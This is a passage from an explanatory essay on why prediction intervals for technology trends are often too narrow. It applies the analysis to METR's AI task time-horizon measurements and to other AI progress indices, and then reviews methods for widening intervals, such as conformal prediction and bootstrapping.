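| Future shocks only | 69 percent | 59 percent | 82 percent | 71 percent |
| Future shocks, estimated drift and estimated volatility | 90 percent | 83 percent | 90 percent | 80 percent |

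A longer record reduces the harm from ignoring parameter error, but it does not make up for a wrong assumption about the shocks. In the second row, coverage at θ = 0.63 is no better with 15 changes than with 5.

The figures for θ = 0.63 are approximate because the formula treats the estimated volatility as unbiased and independent of the forecast error. Farmer and Lafond's simulations suggest that this approximation works reasonably well only with more than about 15 changes. With only five changes, the estimate tends to be too low and varies more than the t distribution allows for. Rough corrections for both problems lower the 59 percent to about 53 percent and the 83 percent to about 77 percent.

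### Residuals and forecast errors

Residuals understate future errors because the parameters are chosen to make the residuals small. For a linear model with p parameters, fitted to n observations with independent scatter of variance σ², the squared residuals average σ²(1 − p/n). The squared distances of new observations at the same dates from the fitted line would average σ²(1 + p/n). For a straight line through 16 prices, typical new errors are therefore 13 percent larger than typical residuals. For three parameters and ten observations, they are 36 percent larger. These figures do not include the additional error from extrapolation.

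The textbook regression formula accounts for the parameters having been estimated from the data. It divides the sum of squared residuals by n − p, the number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters, and adds terms for parameter error. This correction assumes that the forecaster chose the form of the model before seeing the data. In practice, forecasters often try several curves and keep the one that fits best, which tends to be one that happens to match the noise. The chosen model then appears to fit better than it really does, an effect that Picard and Cook, cited by Chatfield, called the optimism principle. *Model Uncertainty and Forecast Accuracy* explains that standard least-squares theory does not apply when the same data are used to choose the model and estimate its parameters.

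Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline data. The standard deviation of the one-step forecast errors was typically about twice that of the residuals, and the ratio was higher for more complicated networks, which forecast less accurately despite fitting the past data more closely. If forecast errors are normal and twice as large as the residuals suggest, a nominal 90 percent interval covers only 59 percent of outcomes.

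### Choosing the wrong model

A simulation in freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) isolates the effect of model choice. It generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from one known model, fitted models to the first 90 observations of each, and checked the intervals for the last ten. When the software had the correct form of the model, coverage was only just below the nominal 80 and 95 percent. When it had to select the form itself, coverage was noticeably lower, and the gap widened with the forecast horizon. The test was mild because the true model was among the candidates and never changed, and because the series were several times as long as most technology records.

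With real data, candidate models can differ by more than any one model's interval suggests. Chatfield describes a study by David Draper of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the 1990 oil price. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Because all ten models forecast the same price, these misses are weaker evidence than ten independent misses would be. Draper estimated that only about 20 percent of the total forecast variance came from uncertainty about the future within the selected model, which is the part forecasters usually report. With normal errors, a 90 percent interval based on a fifth of the true variance covers 54 percent of outcomes.

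S-curves are especially prone to this problem. A logistic curve has three parameters, for early growth, the date of the midpoint and the final level, and early data give little information about the last two. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, fitted the curve to global solar and wind generation using data up to successive end years, and the forecasts varied widely with the end year. A slowdown in wind power between 2012 and 2019 led to curves that levelled off too soon. One published forecast, fitted to data up to 2015, implied that combined wind and solar capacity would saturate at about 1.8 terawatts in 2030, but capacity had already reached 2.4 terawatts by 2023.

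Simple models also forecast better on real cost records, as they did on Clements and Hendry's short simulated records. Baumgärtner cites tests by Nagy and colleagues on about 50 technologies, in which two-parameter models forecast best and every three-parameter model did worse.

When a model uses other variables to make predictions, standard regression intervals also treat the future values of those variables as known, as Tashman (2018) warns in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*. Suppose an experience curve relies on a forecast of average yearly growth in log cumulative production over ten years, and that forecast has a standard error of 0.10. With Lafond and colleagues' estimates for solar, a 90 percent interval that treats production as known would then cover about 81 percent of outcomes.

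### When the drift changes

Even a correct model with well-estimated parameters can produce intervals that are too narrow if the trend changes after the forecast origin. If the drift changes by δ, the forecast error grows by δτ. This extra error can't be estimated from past residuals because the change has not happened yet.

Suppose a log cost has been falling by 0.10 a year with a volatility of 0.10, and the fall slows to 0.05 a year immediately after the forecast origin. The forecaster estimates the drift from 15 past changes and allows correctly for future shocks and for error in the estimate of the old drift. If we treat the volatility as known for simplicity, coverage is as follows.

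| Forecast horizon | Shift in the centre of the errors, in logs | Shift relative to the stated standard deviation | Coverage of the 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.5 | 86 percent |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 1.0 | 75 percent |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 1.2 | 66 percent |
| 20 years | 1.00 | 1.5 | 57 percent |

The allowance for estimation error also grows with the horizon, which makes the shift smaller relative to the stated standard deviation. At 20 years the shift is 1.5 stated standard deviations, but it would be 2.2 if the forecaster had counted only future shocks.

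The old rate has a standard error of 0.026, so a difference of 0.05 is slightly less than two standard errors even if the forecaster eventually learns the new rate exactly. A conventional test would therefore not be likely to detect a halving of the rate of progress, even after decades of later data.

### Can pooled errors absorb the breaks?

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear trend breaks in their cost records, but argue that their hindcasts include the resulting errors and that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their correction for autocorrelation may partly be a correction for breaks, since their estimate of the autocorrelation parameter θ was much smaller from the individual records than from the pooled hindcast errors.

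This argument is good for average coverage but weaker for a technology whose trend has broken. Suppose the drift changes by the amount above, in either direction, in one forecast out of five. At ten years, making every interval 14 percent wider would bring pooled coverage to 90 percent, with 94 percent for technologies without a break and 74 percent for those with one. If breaks hit a whole sector in the same decade, a planner who depends on that sector would have only 74 percent coverage for every technology in it.

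A correction estimated from short windows may also be too small for forecasts based on long ones. In the same example, breaks add 17 percent to the ten-year error variance when the forecaster uses five past changes, and 38 percent when the forecaster uses 33, as in the solar forecast. The percentage is lower with five changes because estimation error is already large.

Farmer and Lafond's check with longer estimation windows is some evidence against frequent, large breaks, but it could easily miss moderate ones. In the example, if the window grew from five past changes to 16, the mean squared error would be only about 12 percent higher than predicted by a correction based on the five-change window.

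### Trends that earn a place on the chart

People usually extend trends that already look impressive, and part of that apparent progress is luck. Suppose the log of a technology's cost falls by 0.03 a year on average, with a volatility of 0.10. Over 15 yearly changes, the estimated fall must be at least about 0.035 a year to pass a one-sided 10 percent test for improvement, the kind Farmer and Lafond used to select technologies. The 43 percent of records that pass have an average estimated fall of about 0.054, nearly twice the true rate. A ten-year forecast from one of these records will typically be too low by 0.24 in logs, which means the actual cost will be about 27 percent higher than forecast.

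Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts may understate this error because Farmer and Lafond selected the technologies with hindsight. They excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose log cost rose by 0.13 a year.

The selection of technologies can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Baumgärtner describes a study that examined about 40 technologies and concluded that renewables were unlikely to grow by more than 15 percent a year. Only four of the technologies had grown that fast, but the sample omitted mobile phones and internet use, which both grew by as much as 30 percent a year. Solar generation has grown by an average of 32 percent a year over 45 years.

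### Too narrow or off centre

Underestimating the effects of random shocks, parameter error and autocorrelation mainly makes intervals too narrow, so outcomes miss on both sides. For a given forecast, a change in drift or a selected trend puts the interval off centre, so most misses fall on one side. Either problem can lower the coverage rate, so it helps to count misses above and below the interval separately.

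*Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 2001) reports how often outcomes fell outside 95 percent intervals in the first M-competition. For forecasts six years ahead by one standard method, 33.1 percent of outcomes were above the interval and 8.8 percent were below it, so coverage was 58 percent. If the errors were normal, the intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been and were centred about half a standard deviation too low. Correcting only the centre would have raised coverage to 63 percent, so most of the shortfall came from narrowness. Some of that narrowness may be an artefact, because the competition's researchers appear to have widened the intervals incorrectly as the horizon lengthened.

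The units can also affect whether forecasts look biased. Alberth's *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (2007) found that experience-curve forecasts had little bias in logs but overstated cost reductions in money terms, where errors have a longer upper tail.

An off-centre interval has to be made much wider to restore its coverage. In the drift example, the ten-year interval would have to be 52 percent wider in logs to cover 90 percent of outcomes, extending a factor of 2.8 either way instead of 2.0. Almost no outcomes would fall in the range added on the low side. Moving the centre up by 0.5 would restore coverage without widening the interval, but the forecaster would have to know in advance which way to move it.

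Armstrong and Collopy found that forecasters can often tell which side of a forecast the outcome will fall on when the extrapolated trend conflicts with the expected effect of outside forces. They coded annual series by the direction in which those forces should push them, such as upward for cement production in Turkey, and examined 671 forecasts with such a conflict. The outcome lay on the expected side of the forecast 69 percent of the time at one year and 89 percent at six. These forecasts came from only 20 series, so there were far fewer than 671 independent results, but the pattern was consistent enough for Armstrong and Collopy to suggest shifting such intervals towards the expected side.

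That could help a forecaster whose data end during a temporary rise in a technology's cost. But most technology forecasts extend a fall that everyone expects to continue, so there is no conflict between the trend and expectations to show which way to shift the interval.

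## Intervals around AI trends and the outcomes so far

AI forecasts often extend trends that are even shorter than most technology cost records. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It tracks each model's task time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the time a person needs. The model's horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon of the models they tested, at 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months (212 days) since 2019.

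### What the published ranges show

METR's range around a single model's score describes only the uncertainty in that measurement, though it is easy to mistake for a prediction interval. For example, METR's (2026) revised estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 60 minutes, with a range of 32 to 106. METR calculates these ranges by resampling the tasks and the attempts, so they show how much the score might change with a different selection of tasks.

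The range for the trend is narrower. Kwa and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time. A time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025 would grow to 4.3 hours a year later at the faster rate and 2.7 hours at the slower one. Like a confidence band, this range doesn't include the scatter of new models around the trend line.

Kwa and colleagues also estimated when a model would reach a task time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their 80 percent range runs from late 2028 to early 2031. This range is closer to a confidence interval for when the fitted line reaches 167 hours than to a prediction interval. They obtained it by randomly varying the tasks, attempts, models and methods behind the past trend. It leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work. They say these two factors account for most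 of their uncertainty, and they expected real forecasts to have larger errors.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a true prediction interval in January 2026 for the highest task time horizon at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours, which gives an interval with 60 percent nominal coverage. She based it on judgment as well as the fitted trend. By March, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecast already seemed much too conservative to her, and she guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours.

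### Seven record-setting models after March 2025

Kwa and colleagues' paper doesn't give prediction intervals, but their data are enough to calculate them. Eleven of the models they tested set a record on release, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in February 2019, which scored about two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A line fitted to the natural logarithms of the eleven scores rises by 1.21 a year, which is a doubling every 209 days. The standard deviation of the scatter around the line, s, is 0.35, and the 90 percent t multiplier is 1.83.

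The random walk with drift needs an adjustment because the gaps between model releases vary. More than 21 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but only 38 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If shocks accumulate steadily, the variance of a change is proportional to the gap between releases. Dividing each change's deviation from the drift by the square root of the gap puts all the changes on a yearly scale. The drift is then 1.24 a year and the volatility K is 0.79. The error variance is K²(τ + τ²/T), where T is the six years the record covers and replaces the number of past changes.

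The table compares the resulting 90 percent intervals with METR's revised estimates for the next seven models to set a record. The last column uses only the six most recent of the eleven models, from GPT-4o onwards. All figures are in hours.

| Model and release date | METR's estimate | Line through 11 models | Random walk with drift | Line through the last 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 2.0 | 0.4–1.6, outside | 0.7–2.0, on the limit | 0.8–2.3, inside |
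| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 | 0.6–2.4, outside | 0.6–4.7, inside | 1.5–5.0, inside |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.0 | 0.8–3.4, outside | 0.7–9.0, inside | 2.3–10.3, inside |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 | 0.8–3.5, outside | 0.7–9.4, inside | 2.4–10.8, inside |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6.6 | 0.9–3.7, outside | 0.7–10.4, inside | 2.6–12.2, inside |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 | 1.1–4.4, outside | 0.7–14.5, inside | 3.4–18.3, inside |
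| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | at least 16 | 1.3–5.5, outside | 0.7–20.7, unclear | 4.5–28.5, unclear |

All seven scores are above the interval from the eleven-model line. Doubling every seven months from 59 minutes gives about three hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was four times that, and even GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out the same month without setting a record, scored 6.5 hours. These misses all share one forecast origin, so their size matters more than their number. Claude Opus 4.6's score is 4.4 stated standard deviations above the line's forecast. If the statistical model were correct, an error that large in that direction would have a probability below one in a thousand.

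The line's forecasts also started too low. The last three of the eleven models were above the line, each by more than the one before. The line's estimate of the frontier in February 2025 was 41 minutes, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 59 minutes, 43 percent above the line.

The random walk did much better, but this was partly due to a single pair of releases. More than half of its estimated variance comes from the 38 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the record rose from 9 to 18 minutes. Errors in the two scores do not shrink when the releases are close together, so dividing by a short gap can greatly exaggerate the volatility. Without that change, K would be about 0.57, and o3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview would all fall outside their intervals.

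The random-walk intervals are also too wide to be much use to a planner. The interval for February 2026 runs from 42 minutes to 14.5 hours. Its lower end is below a record that had already been set, and a record can go down only if someone revises the scores. Almost a tenth of the interval's probability is therefore on outcomes that could not occur without such a revision. Every score was above the random walk's median forecast.

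### Revised scores and harder tasks

METR's revision in January 2026 changed which forecasts count as misses. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5's score rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the scores of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

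On the original tasks, five models set records between April and November 2025. Four of them were inside the interval from the eleven-model line, though o3 and GPT-5 were only just inside. On the revised tasks, all four record-setters from the same period were outside the interval. Refitting the line to the earlier models' revised scores does not change this. Coverage for this period was therefore 80 percent on the original tasks and zero on the revised tasks.

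METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR corrected its calculations again in March 2026, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's score from 14.5 hours to about 12. The earlier figure was almost exactly at the upper limit of the random-walk interval.

Measurement error makes some of the other results doubtful too. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That whole interval is above the line's upper limit of 4.4 hours, so the line's miss is fairly secure. The interval also extends well past the random walk's upper limit of 14.5 hours, which makes the random walk's hit doubtful. For o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the range around each score overlaps the line's interval, so a different sample of tasks could have turned any of these misses into a hit.

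The scores are uncertain partly because there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the original tasks, points out that only 14 of them took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. In the revised set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which left few tasks that could distinguish it from a better model. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the result for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

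Errors in the human times affect coverage less than their size suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times could move the scores by a factor of 2.3 either way. But if it moved every score by the same factor, the forecasts and outcomes would shift together, and the hits and misses would stay the same. Including the uncertainty in human times changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 percent. A bias that grows with task length could affect coverage more. For example, METR might have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

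The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the scores of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The jump from 9 to 18 minutes that widened the random-walk intervals so much lies entirely within the flat region, so it may reflect only a small improvement in ability.

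METR's latest results use newer tasks, so they are not comparable with the earlier results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that task time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. The new set includes much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Joining the two series would show a rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, a doubling roughly every eight months. That would wrongly suggest a slowdown, because the tasks became harder.

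Cotra's forecast of 15 to 40 hours for the end of 2026 has the same problem. It concerned the earlier tasks, on which Cotra later expected models to exceed 100 hours. A score of 27 hours on the later tasks therefore wouldn't confirm the forecast, even though it falls within the range.

### Signs of a faster trend

The last column of the table suggests that the trend had steepened before the forecast was made. The line through the six latest models doubles every 117 days and gives a median of 7.9 hours for February 2026. Its intervals contain the six scores that METR could measure properly. Five of those scores are above the median forecast, and Gemini 3 Pro's is below it.

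A forecaster would have needed some luck to choose this line in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have been faster since 2024, but they had much less confidence in that trend because it rested on six models released within ten months. In August 2025 the evidence still looked mixed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

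*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested for a change of pace more systematically. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data for each of four measures, measured the curves' errors on later releases, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead.

The four measures were METR's task time horizon (in logs), an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On all but the WeirdML index, the best forecasts came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line fitted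 the WeirdML index best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could have missed a break in the trend.

The comparison is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about how well anyone could have forecast it. The tests on METR's measure start in January 2024, eight months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. A forecaster at that point could not have known to fit a separate line for such models. Several other accelerating curves were about as accurate on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch AI compared the size of forecast errors but did not test prediction intervals, so the results do not show whether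 intervals around the best curve would have had the right coverage.

The acceleration may have come at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, then the leader. Anthropic's progress accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025, and it took the lead. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of this second acceleration, and METR is uncertain about the cause. If nostalgebraist is right, a record that follows whichever company is ahead can keep rising quickly after the first company's acceleration has ended. A forecaster who knew only the combined record would struggle to tell one lasting change from two separate ones.

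### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows an even sharper break. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the losses of 13 OpenAI models released since 2022. The line they fitted, which has one bend, falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Extending the old line for nine months gives a fall of about 0.02, compared with about 0.12 on the new line.

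The steeper part covers only nine months, and Cotra and Denain placed the bend in their line where it best fits the data. This tends to exaggerate the difference between the slopes, although a sevenfold change is hard to explain that way alone. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and the accumulated improvements then arrived together in a model released around March 2026. On this account, the loss was catching up, and forecasters should not expect the new slope to last.

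Kaplan (2026) published the corresponding curve for Anthropic in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so forecasters can now compare a second company's record. Kaplan notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The loss can therefore improve at a different pace from the abilities users see.

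The measures disagree about 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index and another index, the MCI, do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A forecast of AI progress could therefore count as a hit on one measure and a miss on another in the same year.

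### How many outcomes there are to score

So far, the March 2025 forecast has only one complete one-year outcome and no two-year outcomes. Forecasts from earlier dates add little. The fifth record-setting model in METR's data came out in November 2023, and fitting a line to fewer than five would make little sense. That leaves two separate one-year periods and one two-year period before April 2026, when scores reached the limit of the revised tasks.

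The other series cover much the same years. The Epoch Capabilities Index leaves out models from before 2023, and Epoch AI's tests of it start in June 2024, which leaves time for two separate one-year outcomes and one two-year outcome by December 2026. OpenAI's loss record begins in 2022. If a forecaster fits the trend to the first two years, the record also provides two one-year outcomes and one two-year outcome.

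These add up to six outcomes at one year and three at two, but they are far from independent. The series include many of the same models, and some share test questions. FrontierMath, for instance, contributes to both the Epoch Capabilities Index and the mathematics index. Epoch AI rescales scores from FrontierMath's first version because about 40 percent of the problems contained errors, and a further correction could move both indices at once. If misses on any two series have a correlation of 0.5, which is only a rough guess, three series provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones. That leaves about three independent outcomes at one year and one or two at two years, far fewer than the twenty or so needed to detect even intervals that are much too narrow.

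More frequent releases do not solve this problem. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days apart, so they provide nearly the same information about a forecast made in February. The list of records also has gaps because METR does not test every notable model. Its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a score.

### A broken trend or intervals that were too narrow

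The misses may have occurred because the trend broke. The line through the six latest models forecast well, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, and the spread of reasoning models is a plausible cause. The faster pace has also lasted. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR reported the same figure in November, though on different tasks. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of computing.

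The other reading is that the intervals were too narrow from the start. The last three of the eleven models had already drifted above the fitted line, and the regression interval treats such deviations as independent scatter. The random-walk intervals, based on the same eleven scores, contained most of the later scores without assuming any break. But they had to be very wide, and their width depended heavily on one pair of scores.

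Both readings are probably partly right. The acceleration seems real, but it began before March 2025 and the data already showed a slight sign of it, so an unforeseeable event did not cause the forecast to fail. An interval that allowed for uncertainty about the slope would have extended much higher.

Another year of data may not settle the question either. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the long-run drift gives about 41 hours a year later, and a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 120. A random-walk interval as wide as the one from 2025 would extend from 41 hours to nearly 200, so it would contain both figures. Results on the revised tasks from January 2026 could not distinguish the two, because METR trusts those tasks only up to 16 hours.

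## Methods for widening intervals and what they achieve

In March 2025, a forecaster could have used several methods to make the intervals around the AI trend more reliable. Most of them replace some of a model's theoretical assumptions with the observed errors of past forecasts. Errors from the same series are the most relevant, but there are very few of them when the record is short. Forecasts of other technologies provide thousands more, though AI may not resemble those technologies.

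### Intervals from past forecast errors

Chatfield describes a procedure that Williams and Goodman proposed in 1971. The forecaster runs hindcasts with a growing window and collects the errors at each horizon. Adding the 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors at a given horizon to a new forecast gives a 90 percent interval. Williams and Goodman tried this on monthly counts of business telephone lines. The forecast errors followed a skewed gamma distribution more closely than a normal one. Chatfield calls the results promising and thinks the computation, heavy by the standards of the early 1970s, discouraged others from using the method.

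The errors of earlier forecasts reflect everything that went wrong with them, including badly estimated parameters and a badly chosen model. If those forecasts were usually too low, using percentiles of their errors to set the interval also moves it up.

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, tested the idea on simulated series of 120 observations and based each forecast on the latest 30. The table compares nominal 80 percent intervals from the model's formula with intervals based on the mean and standard deviation of past forecast errors.

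| Mistake in the forecasting model | Steps ahead | Coverage using the formula | Coverage using past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model returns to an average, but the series is a random walk | 10 | 67 percent | 73 percent |
| Model is a random walk, but the series returns to an average | 10 | 92 percent | 77 percent |
| Every forecast is off by one standard deviation of the shocks | 1 | 59 percent | 79 percent |

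Using past errors widened the intervals in the first case and narrowed them in the second, without the forecaster needing to know which mistake the model contained. It did not fully restore coverage ten steps ahead, even with 120 observations, the minimum Lee and Scholtes recommend at that horizon.

The method assumes that the series, or the series of its changes, is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A log cost with constant drift and volatility meets this condition. Lee and Scholtes also require a fixed estimation window. With a growing window, later forecasts use better parameter estimates, so earlier errors are a poor guide to the next error.

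Technology records are usually too short to set interval widths from past forecast errors. With 16 annual prices, and test forecasts that each estimate the drift from five annual changes, there are six overlapping errors at a five-year horizon and only one at ten years. If the forecaster then uses all 15 changes for the real forecast, the five-year interval will be about 22 percent too wide, because the test forecasts estimated the drift less precisely.

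### Widening by Chebyshev's inequality

In 1988 Gardner proposed keeping the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon but replacing the normal multiplier with a larger one from Chebyshev's inequality. The inequality guarantees that at most 1/k² of outcomes lie k or more standard deviations from the mean, whatever the distribution. For a 90 percent interval, the multiplier k is √10, or 3.16, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution, which makes the interval 92 percent wider in logs.

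If the errors are normal and the forecaster has the right standard deviation, the Chebyshev interval covers 99.8 percent of outcomes, so most of its extra width is unnecessary. It is more useful when the stated standard deviation is too small. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, the normal interval covers 59 percent of outcomes and the Chebyshev interval covers 89 percent.

Armstrong and Collopy report that Gardner's wider intervals improved coverage. They say he used errors from genuine forecasts, but Lee and Scholtes classify his method as based on residuals. Residuals are usually smaller than forecast errors, so intervals based on them are narrower and lose some of the added coverage.

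The width of the Chebyshev interval is hard to justify in a long forecast. In the sixteen-price example, the random-walk interval for a price ten years ahead runs from 13 cents to $1.08. The Chebyshev interval runs from 5 cents to $2.55, around the same median of 37 cents.

Armstrong and Collopy object that widening an interval symmetrically does not correct for asymmetric errors, because the interval will be too wide on one side and too narrow on the other. In the first M-competition, 28.2 percent of outcomes six years ahead were above the 95 percent intervals from Brown's exponential smoothing, and 10.5 percent were below them. If those errors were normal, replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with Chebyshev's 4.47 would have raised coverage from 61 to 95 percent. But 0.8 percent of outcomes would still have been below the interval and 4.0 percent above it, so a planner worried about high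 values would have faced more than the intended 2.5 percent risk.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses past errors, but it comes with an exact guarantee for small samples. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, set out the usual version. The forecaster fits a model to one part of the data and measures its absolute errors on n other observations, known as the calibration set. After ranking these errors from smallest to largest, the forecaster takes the one at position

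⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval is the new forecast plus or minus that error.

The guarantee assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. With nine calibration errors, it has a nine in ten chance of not being the largest of the ten, so the largest past error gives a 90 percent interval. With eight, the formula requires the ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so only an infinitely wide interval guarantees 90 percent coverage. An 80 percent interval needs at least four errors, because 0.8 × 5 = 4, whereas with three the formula would require a fourth.

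Nine errors are enough for the guarantee but not for a stable interval. If the errors are normal with mean zero, the half-width averages 1.84 standard deviations, only 12 percent more than if the forecaster knew the distribution. But the half-width depends entirely on the largest error, so it is below 1.2 standard deviations in a tenth of cases and above 2.5 in another tenth. The chance that a particular interval's true coverage is below 80 percent is 0.8⁹, or 13 percent.

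A trend can easily break exchangeability. If a forecaster fits a line to years 1 to 10, calibrates it on years 11 to 19 and forecasts year 20, any error in the slope affects the forecast more each year. The chance that the year-20 error is the largest of the ten is therefore much higher than the one in ten that exchangeability implies. Making all the forecasts at the same horizon, from successive origins, removes this problem if the drift and volatility are constant, but the forecast periods still overlap. Getting nine five-year errors without overlap would require 51 annual prices if each trend is fitted to five annual changes.

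According to Stocker and colleagues, ordinary conformal intervals remain approximately valid when a series is stationary and its dependence fades quickly. They consider changes in the distribution the more serious problem and describe several kinds of time-series methods that try to handle them.

One approach gives recent errors more weight. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues proved that suitable weights reduce the loss of coverage when the data drift, and tried them on electricity and election forecasting. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) questions whether the method suits time series, because it still requires observations close to the current one to be roughly interchangeable. Weighting also requires more data. If each error counts 5 percent less than the one after it, a finite 90 percent interval needs at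 least 13 errors instead of nine.

EnbPI, introduced in *Conformal prediction for time series* (2020), combines many models fitted to resampled data and takes its errors from a sliding window. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes that EnbPI's approximate guarantee assumes stationary errors that become nearly independent as the time between them grows. After a change in drift, a window of nine annual errors would take nine years to drop all the errors from before the change. Other methods treat whole blocks of years as interchangeable, but nine five-year blocks require 45 years of errors.

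Gibbs and Candès instead adjust the interval after each outcome. For a target of 90 percent, the method raises the working coverage level after a miss by nine times as much as it lowers it after a hit. This forces long-run coverage towards 90 percent even if the distribution changes, but *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* points out that it gives no guarantee for an individual forecast. If each miss raises the working level by 4.5 percentage points, the guarantee still allows average coverage to be as much as five percentage points off target after 380 outcomes. That delay may be acceptable for hourly electricity demand, but it makes the guarantee of little value for an annual technology price.

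### Bootstrapping and averaging over models

A bootstrap simulates possible futures from the fitted model. At each step it draws a past residual at random, adds it to the model's forecast and continues from there. After thousands of simulated paths, the 5th and 95th percentiles at each horizon form a 90 percent interval. Refitting the model to simulated histories makes the interval also account for uncertainty in the estimated parameters. The method doesn't require normally distributed errors, but it assumes that the model is right and that future shocks will resemble past ones.

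This assumption limits what the bootstrap can correct. Chatfield cites a 1995 study by Meade and Islam in which bootstrap intervals for growth curves, the family that includes S-curves, were "far too narrow". He adds that practitioners tend to suppress poor results of this kind, so published results may make the method look better than it is.

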